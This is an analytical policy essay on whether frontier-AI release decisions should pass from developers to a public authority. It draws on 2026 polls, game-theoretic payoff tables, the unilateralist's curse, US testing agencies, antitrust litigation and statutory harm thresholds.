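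The United States came close to this case in autumn 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump had resisted slowing AI development because of competition from China. It also describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

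In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. When asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 3% said a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% not at all. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

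These answers show strong support for outside limits on developers, but none of the questions asked who should make the final decision on a particular model. Someone could support independent standards and still want the company to decide whether to release a model that meets them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but some of those voters may oppose anyone building it.

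Distrust of companies also does not imply trust in politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

Government approval of a model does not by itself mean that the public has consented. Arizona's policy allowed the self-driving tests, but Maheshwari and Nyholm still count the residents as dominated because no procedure required anyone to consult them. However, a government does not lose its authority because of an unfavourable poll. Elected governments often do unpopular things, and voters judge them on many issues at once.

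Authorisation is stronger when a legislature has voted on the acceptable level of risk, officials publish their reasons, and people can challenge the decision in court. By that standard, the American review of June 2026 gives weak authorisation, since it rests on an executive order and Congress has not voted on how much risk to accept. Voters can replace a government that misjudges an ordinary risk, but doing so cannot reverse a pandemic, so the case for an explicit vote beforehand is strongest for irreversible harms.

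Even if most citizens approved a risk that fell mainly on a minority, Hansson's rule would require a fair arrangement for that minority, because each person holds the right separately.

Developers can reasonably reply that the public may have already authorised companies to decide, since legislatures know that companies release powerful models and have mostly chosen disclosure laws over approval requirements. This argument has some force in California, where elected officials considered and rejected a stricter bill. But a legislature that lets each company choose its own level of danger has not said how much danger the public accepts. Congress's failure to act is even weaker evidence of public authorisation, because a legislature can fail to act for many reasons.

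### Permission and expertise

The argument from consent supports public authorisation, but it does not show that officials would judge a model's risks better than its developer would. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even though the surgeon knows more about the operation.

Hadfield and Freedman similarly distinguish a democratic gap from a technical one. The democratic gap is that companies now choose which risks society accepts, although only a government has the public authority to settle such questions of values. The technical gap is that governments lack the knowledge to turn a demand for safety into workable tests. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private organisations to verify that they are met. Freedman runs Fathom, which published the article and promotes this model, but the distinction does not depend on the proposal.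 A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the measurement to public scientists or independent evaluators.

However, the developer can't be the only one measuring the risk. If it decides by itself whether its model meets the public limit, it regains much of the discretion that the limit took away. It could also obtain permission by understating the danger, in which case the public would not really have consented, just as a patient has not if the surgeon hid the risks. A developer that wants public permission therefore has to show its evidence, including test results that count against release, to someone able to check it.

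## The argument from competition between developers

Even a developer that shared all its evidence and would rather hold a model back might release it because a competitor was about to release a similar one. In a race, firms knowingly take risks that they would all prefer to avoid, because a firm that held back alone would lose too much. Reckless decisions can also occur without commercial pressure, when several well-meaning developers judge the same act separately and the most optimistic one goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

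### Why a firm does not slow down alone

Suppose two firms compete for $100 billion of future profit. Each can slow down to finish its safety work or press on. If they move at the same pace, they split the profit equally. If only one presses on, it takes $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits. The chance of a disaster is zero if both slow down, 20% if one presses on and 40% if both do. The table gives each firm's expected profit in billions of dollars, with firm A's first.

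| | B slows down | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| A presses on | 64, 16 | 30, 30 |

A earns more by pressing on whether B slows down ($64 billion instead of $50 billion) or presses on ($30 billion instead of $16 billion). B faces the same choice, so both press on and each expects $30 billion, when each could have expected $50 billion if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar contest, in which the risk of disaster rises as the leading firm's capabilities get further ahead of safety research. In that model, firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted outsiders' losses, which the table leaves out.

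The result depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of disaster were 50% with one firm pressing on and 70% with both, a firm that pressed on against a cautious rival would expect only $40 billion. It would do better to slow down if it trusted the rival to do the same. If it expected the rival to press on, it would press on too, because it would expect $15 billion from doing so and $10 billion from slowing down. Firms in this position need a way to check on each other more than they need an authority to force them to slow down.

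When the risk is small, the firms may not want to slow down. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely expect a total of 59 points each. Two who never do expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Both do better by being unsafe if the chance of disaster is below about 13%. Real developers with such payoffs would accept a 10% risk of a catastrophe, and no agreement between them would protect anyone else.

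People inside the companies describe the pressure themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement on the pace of AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the statement, which describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

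### Anthropic's six-week delay

Four months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

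The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the effect much lower. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so the company gave up much less than six weeks of progress.

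Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model to help build more capable ones. If it kept this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the group expects full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from the group's own model, and the longer-range ones are very uncertain.

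Days of delay only partly measure whether the six weeks served their purpose, because better security could prevent a theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. Still, the episode shows only that a leading company can tolerate a short delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race. A company in third place has less room to wait, and in the race experiment, falling behind drove players to develop unsafely.

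Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, through a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, and that a company racing to be the safest leader also encourages others to race for the lead. The mechanism is most plausible for practices that cost a company less than the talent they attract is worth. A year without a new model would cost far more, and even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats limits on the pace of progress as a step that requires coordination across the industry and, in part, government support.

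### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if no developer cared about profit and each wanted only what is best for the public, one developer's error could override the caution of all the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this kind of error with the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

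Suppose ten developers could each release a model that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 65%. With five developers that chance would be 41%, and with twenty, 88%. To bring the combined risk from ten developers down to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

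The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers judge independently. Developers hire from the same small group of specialists and may rely on the same tests, so a flaw in one test could mislead them all. Suppose that half the time the ten developers all reach the same verdict, and that this shared verdict is wrong in 10% of cases. The other half of the time, they judge independently. The table shows how often the dangerous model is released under three ways of deciding.

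| How the ten developers judge | Each decides for itself | Majority vote | One decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 65% | 0.015% | 10% |
| Together half the time | 38% | 5% | 10% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between developers' errors weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it weakens the majority vote much more. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a similar result from a simulation. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all of them are wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between the factors behind their judgments, they are all wrong about once in 67. A public body that relied on the developers' own tests would share their errors, so an independent source of evidence is worth more than another opinion on the same evidence.

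Developers could avoid the unilateralist's curse without an authority if they were humble enough about their own judgment. A developer that sees nine others holding back should wonder what it has missed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate of the net benefit should be before it goes ahead, in a model where the typical error is one unit. An actor alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four it should exceed 1. They doubt that real people would manage such reasoning, and a developer that stands to make billions from a release has a further motive to trust its own estimate.

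The curse also assumes that everyone is considering the same act. This fits publishing weights well, because once one developer publishes a dangerous capability, the others achieve little by holding back. It fits ordinary deployment less well, because each developer offers its own model and can withdraw it, so a mistake exposes fewer people and may not last.

Where the curse applies, a single decision-maker helps even if it is no wiser than the firms. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias toward acting. In the example, a public authority that erred as often as each developer would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 65% to 10%.

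### The cost of blocking a safe model

The same authority would hold back safe models more often. Suppose the authority and each developer also have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous. If ten developers decide independently, the chance that all of them hold the model back is one in ten billion, compared with 10% if the authority decides.

Whether the transfer is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how much damage each kind of mistake does. If one model in 100 is dangerous, then out of every 10,000 models the authority would prevent the release of about 55 dangerous ones and block 990 safe ones. The transfer would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model did more than 18 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. If one model in 1,000 were dangerous, it would have to do more than about 180 times as much.

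A pandemic would exceed either figure if the alternative was a few months without a better model. A wave of online fraud might not, and blocking a model that would have led to a major medical treatment could lead to many deaths. The argument therefore supports a single decision-maker for catastrophic risks, but gives little support to one that reviews every product.

If several authorities each had a veto, the curse would work in reverse, because the most pessimistic one would decide. If ten bodies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, and any of them could block it, the model would be blocked about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support. A country that lets federal officials, state officials and several agencies each stop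 a release could have the same problem.

### Rivals abroad

An American authority cannot stop a Chinese developer. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, responded to the employees' statement by asking why China would hold back just because American developers did. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic nation decides if everyone defers to national law.

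A national authority would still reduce the number of separate decisions, so even a partial transfer can help. If seven of the ten developers were American, one American authority would leave four decision-makers, and the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 65% to 34%. If a second authority controlled the three foreign developers, the chance would fall to 19%. These figures again assume independent errors.

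The effect on the race is less certain. An authority that slowed every American firm equally would remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival. It could also delay development for longer than one firm could alone. Amodei estimates that American developers are a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company could therefore delay by a few months at most without losing its lead, while the whole country could delay by perhaps six to twelve. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports, which might lengthen the country's lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

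Governments may also race each other. An older article in Just Security observed that most states worried more about regulating AI too much than too little, for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. A government that saw AI as a source of military power might value winning more than any company does. If it had the final say over training runs, it could speed them up, and transferring the decisions to it would then increase the danger.

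However, a race between governments need not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. In this model, self-interest could lead both to accept a moratorium if the harm from losing control exceeds the benefit of winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Both arguments work only if the governments believe in the danger, and each would want proof that the other had stopped. The United States took steps in September 2026 toward an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would help the two countries share warnings but would not oblige either to slow down.

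### When an agreement between firms would be enough

Competitors sometimes restrain themselves without a law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. This precedent may not apply to AI companies, because they would be giving up revenue rather than some months of research.

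AI companies that tried something similar would also risk breaking competition law. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to let developers hold certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek triple damages and an injunction under the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. They rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because public support for an idea is weaker than a commitment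 to act on it.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They object only to the companies doing so together. If they are right, the law lets a firm slow down alone, even though it may fall behind its rivals, but forbids the joint slowdown that would reduce that risk. A statute that slowed every firm equally would avoid this problem because it would not require them to agree.

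Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that kept out competitors. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety.

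Sharing test results and incident reports is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down. It is also the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest for the unilateralist's curse, since developers who see the same evidence may stop disagreeing. An agreement between firms could therefore deal with many honest mistakes, but some disagreements would remain, and a determined optimist could still go ahead.

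An agreement on pace would have to meet stricter conditions. Every firm able to build a comparable model would have to join, because any firm that stayed out would benefit from the others' restraint. Each would also need a way to detect cheating. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, which could be enough if firms would gladly slow down once they trusted their rivals. In a true prisoner's dilemma, cheating would also have to carry a penalty larger than the profit from it. In the first table, a firm gains $14 billion by pressing on while its rival slows down.

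Even a lawful agreement on the pace of development that every firm kept would reflect only the losses the firms themselves feared. If outsiders bore most of the harm, the agreed pace could still be too fast, and a public authority would have to set the limit. It could impose a single waiting period on all the firms without judging each model separately.

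## Whether a public body would decide better

Officials need little judgment to apply one waiting period to every model, but they need a great deal to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, and they may judge badly. Unpaid damages, lack of consent and competition are reasons to distrust a firm's decision, but they do not show that a public body would decide better. These problems justify transferring the decision only if the public body would make fewer serious mistakes than the firm, or mistakes that are easier to correct.

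Someone persuaded by the argument from consent might accept a slightly less accurate decision from an accountable body. But accuracy still matters, because the people at risk want to survive as well as have a say in the decision.

### Comparing the mistakes

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 models are dangerous. The firms' specialists recognise 90 of them, but executives under commercial pressure release 30 of those anyway. With the 10 that nobody recognised, 40 dangerous models get out. Officials recognise only 70 but block all of them, so they make the worst mistake, releasing a dangerous model, 30 times rather than 40.

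Suppose the public body also wrongly blocks 10% of the 9,900 safe models, while the firms block none. Transferring the decisions would then prevent 10 dangerous releases but wrongly block 990 safe models. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than 99 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

If each of those blocks lasted a year and a good appeal process cut that to a month, the figure would fall from 99 to about 8, assuming the harm from a block is proportional to its length. A public body that is often wrong can therefore still decide better than a firm if it corrects its mistakes quickly. This advantage is greatest where the firm's mistake would be irreversible, as when it publishes a model's weights.

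### Officials know less than developers

Officials can know less than the firms and still decide better, but only up to a point. If they recognised only 60 of the 100 dangerous models, 40 would get out, as many as under the firms, and the transfer's only effect would be the wrongful blocks.

The best evidence that a public body can know enough to make these decisions comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government office that tests frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI, the American testing centre. This shows that public testers can find weaknesses that matter to developers. But AISI has no power to block a release, so its record can't show how often it would block one wrongly.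 Finding a flaw is also easier than judging whether a model's benefits outweigh the danger.

Officials also know some things developers do not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that few bodies outside government could adequately measure whether a model might leak classified information (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

Much of the remaining gap is in access to models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said that its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing. All five agreements are voluntary, so a developer could leave out the model that most needs testing.

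### Agencies lack staff and money

CAISI has roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold. Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives a wider gap, with CAISI at about an eighth of AISI's budget, because it leaves out a federal loan. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of the value of a $100 billion developer, so the United States could easily afford the same.

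CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The Commerce Department created it in 2025 by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute, a few months after reported firings there (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. According to Transformer, the White House had Burns removed four days later, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported only that the department had decided to go in another direction. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head.

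More money would not have given CAISI the authority to make anyone act on its findings. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the Commerce Department used export controls to force the model offline in June. Transformer found that those tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. According to Gold, the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. AISI lacks regulatory powers too, but it works closely with other British agencies, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

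Congress has considered several ways to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That is the most House budget rules currently allow, but a fifth of the figure in the earlier House draft.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would grant much more power with much less support. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model. Most of the other work would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office has its only basis in one line of the bill's definitions. The Secretary would appoint this person without the Senate confirmation that other under secretaries need. The bill as introduced authorises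 no money for the office and no special pay for technical experts, yet gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main regulations. Congress could fix these problems before passing the bill.

A legislature may give a public body power before making it capable, even though it could do these in the opposite order. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expected that interest in strengthening CAISI might rise suddenly once "some scary thing happens" or people get hurt. A Congress acting in a hurry after an accident could give the final say to an office of 30 people. If developers needed prior approval, such an office would delay safe models because it could not review them in time, and if it had only the power to stop models, it would miss dangerous ones.

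### Officials fear blame for accidents more than for delay

Officials may lose their careers for approving a dangerous model, but they will rarely hear from the people who would have benefited from a safe model they delayed, since nobody can identify those people. Officials who protect themselves will therefore ask for more certainty than the public interest requires.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much damage as holding back a safe model. The best policy would be to release any model with less than about a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe. An official who feels the full blame for a catastrophe but only a tenth of the harm from delay would refuse any model with a risk above 0.01%. A firm that would pay for only a tenth of the catastrophe's damage, but bears all the losses from delay, would accept a risk of up to about 1%. In this example, both thresholds are off by a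 factor of ten, with the official's too low and the firm's too high.

When the possible harm is enormous, an over-cautious official is a less serious problem than a reckless firm. At a 1% risk, the expected harm from releasing a model is about ten times the value lost by holding it back. At 0.01%, the value lost is about ten times the expected harm, but the public loses at most the value of one delayed model. The official's caution has little to recommend it for everyday harms, which firms can pay for.

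Events in 2026 do not show that American officials are always too cautious. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Gold reported that Anthropic thought the June export-control order was overblown and not based on technical facts, but a temporary halt can be sensible even if the model later proves safe.

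American officials also face pressure to be lenient, because many fear falling behind China. The first focus area that NIST (2026), CAISI's parent institute, listed for the centre in March was supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the economy. Superiors who care most about adoption will blame officials for delay. How cautious officials are therefore depends partly on how a legislature designs their job. It could require the public body to publish how long it holds each model and what is probably lost through the delay, which would make delay harder to ignore.

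### Large firms may shape the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms come to steer their regulator. They might use that influence to keep out rivals. If every approval cost $20 million in tests and paperwork, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on each model, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. Exempting small companies would help, but the exemption would also cover a small company with a dangerous model.

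Gizmodo noted that OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. The request is weak evidence of regulatory capture. A company that can easily afford compliance might hope that a strict regulator will burden its competitors, but it might also sincerely want better testing or prefer a predictable regulator to improvised orders.

Private access to senior officials worries me more than public lobbying does.

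Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models. Its concerns may have been justified, but when a company complains privately to an official with no formal role, nobody else can check or answer the complaint.

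Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. Critics told ABC News that the American centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Hiring increases this risk, because many of the people who can test a frontier model learned how at a developer. Refusing to hire them would leave the public body without much of the expertise it needs. The body could instead forbid its staff to own shares in developers and require them to wait before returning to work for one.

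Firms already decide most releases themselves, so a public body that always agreed with them would approve the same releases. It could still make matters worse by giving dangerous models an official endorsement or by blocking smaller competitors.

### Governments may punish critics or favour friends

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, gives hypothetical examples of how secret control over releases could be abused. A president could give one party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back a model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration has not published its framework for reviewing models, which makes favouritism hard to detect.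 Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, shares the worry about government power, arguing that the power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the main American test of this objection. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply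 Label* (2026).

The department argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might change its model to block military uses the supplier disliked. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for refusing the terms and for its public criticism.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. A week later, a Pentagon official insisted that the label still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

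On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, by two votes to one, under a separate law on procurement security. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

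The dispute was about what the government buys, and any customer may reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But it is still evidence for the objection, because one judge found that officials had used a security power to retaliate against a developer. It also shows that courts may be slow to correct such a mistake. Almost seven months passed between Hegseth's finding and the appeals court's ruling, which is longer than the usual gap between leading American developers.

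Defenders of a transfer can reply that the government used these powers without a licensing law, so Congress would not remove them by declining to pass one. A statute with clear criteria could make abuse easier to prove, but only if it also limited the older powers. Otherwise, officials who lost under the new statute could turn to export controls or procurement.

### The state is also a customer

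In its dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model than the company did. A department with the final say over releases could offer developers approval in return for dropping such restrictions. The Defense Department has a large stake in these models. By September it was deploying versions tuned for military work and preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

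Intelligence agencies have a similar conflict of interest. The June 2026 executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading part in a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers. But the NSA gathers foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computer systems, so it may want to use the abilities it is assessing.

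The NSA also knows more about those abilities than almost anyone. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the NSA's expertise while asking the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research. The NSA could supply test results without deciding what happens to the model. Britain has not separated these roles completely either, since AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and took its interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The overlap matters less while AISI has no power to block anything.

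### Conditions for receiving a power

A public body needs enough technical staff to test models as fast as developers finish them. If it only tested models, it could reasonably start at AISI's size. If it also decided on releases, it would need people to estimate a model's benefits and the losses from delaying its release.

The law should require developers to give the public body access to their models and test results, including versions without safeguards and unfavourable results. If the body's power covers developers' internal use of models, it also needs access to unreleased ones.

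The body should publish its criteria before it applies them. It can keep individual test questions secret, because developers might train their models to pass them, but it should tell developers what level of danger would lead to a refusal.

A public body should give written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, with a classified part where necessary. Favouritism and leniency would appear mainly in the approvals, which no developer has a reason to challenge. People outside the industry therefore need a right of appeal too. Appeals must go to an independent body that can examine classified evidence and decide within weeks.

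Finally, the officials who decide should not answer to those who buy AI for the state, use it for military or intelligence work, or promote the industry. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Defense Department, which would bring it closer to military experts but place it under a department that buys AI and uses it for military work. Leaving it in the Commerce Department creates a milder conflict, because that department's main mission is economic growth. Two former officials told ABC News that CAISI's staff have also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that makes political pressure easier to apply.

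A statute could establish the criteria, the duty to give reasons and the right of appeal immediately, but recruiting staff would take longer. Congress could delay the body's power to refuse a model until outside experts confirmed that it could test models competently. A hostile administration might then underfund the body so that the power never took effect. To discourage this, Congress could impose a fixed waiting period on every new frontier model until the body was ready.

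## How much public exposure should trigger a transfer

A waiting period can cover every frontier model, but if a legislature gives officials the power to refuse models, it has to decide which ones are dangerous enough for that power to apply. It could set an exposure threshold, a level of risk to outsiders above which the decision passes from the developer to a public body.

American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is incomplete because it specifies how severe an incident would have to be but gives no figure for how probable.

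### Size, probability and people exposed

People use the word "risk" for several quantities. The size of a harm is the number of people who would die if it happened, and its probability is the chance that it happens. Expected harm is the product of the two, so a 10% chance of 60 deaths is 6 expected deaths. The number of people exposed includes everyone who might be a victim, even though most of them may not be harmed.

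These quantities can rank the same models in different orders, as three imaginary releases show.

| What the model might do | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths | People exposed | Each person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a hospital network | 40 | Certain | 40 | 4,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Black out a city | 60 | 10% | 6 | 600,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Help someone start a pandemic | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |

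The pandemic has the highest expected death toll of the three, but poses the lowest risk to each person. Only the hospital attack falls below the 50-person threshold, even though it is certain to happen and its expected death toll is more than six times that of the blackout.

Public debate sometimes confuses the number of people exposed with the number harmed. The headline of Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) refers to 50 people being "put at risk", though the article makes the distinction correctly. A release that endangered only 50 people could not meet the threshold, which requires death or serious injury to more than 50.

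### What the 50-person line leaves open

California's SB 53 applies the figure to a "foreseeable and material risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same words and figures to define catastrophic risk. It lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order only if that risk is "imminent". Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and Tech Times UK summarised, would let the government ask a court to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of the same amount of harm.

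None of these words has a numerical threshold. A developer's lawyer could call a 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic immaterial, and an official could reply that 100 expected deaths are plainly material. Both readings are reasonable, and a judge would find little in the text to decide between them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which would have been a harder standard to meet. If "probable" means more likely than not, that wording would have excluded both the blackout and the pandemic.

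The word "imminent" causes a different problem, which is timing. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Someone who downloads a model's published weights might need two years to do serious harm with them. The developer can't reverse the publication after the first day, but on that day officials would struggle to show that the harm was impending. "Imminent" therefore suits an attack already under way much better than an irreversible release. Lawmakers could instead ask whether the last good opportunity to prevent the harm is about to pass.

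The FRONTIER Act does include probability in a different test. Developers with the highest revenue and spending would have to hire licensed evaluators to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. This is close to a test of expected harm, but it also counts benefits. An optimistic forecast of medical discoveries could therefore offset a great deal of danger, so the result would depend heavily on who made the forecast.

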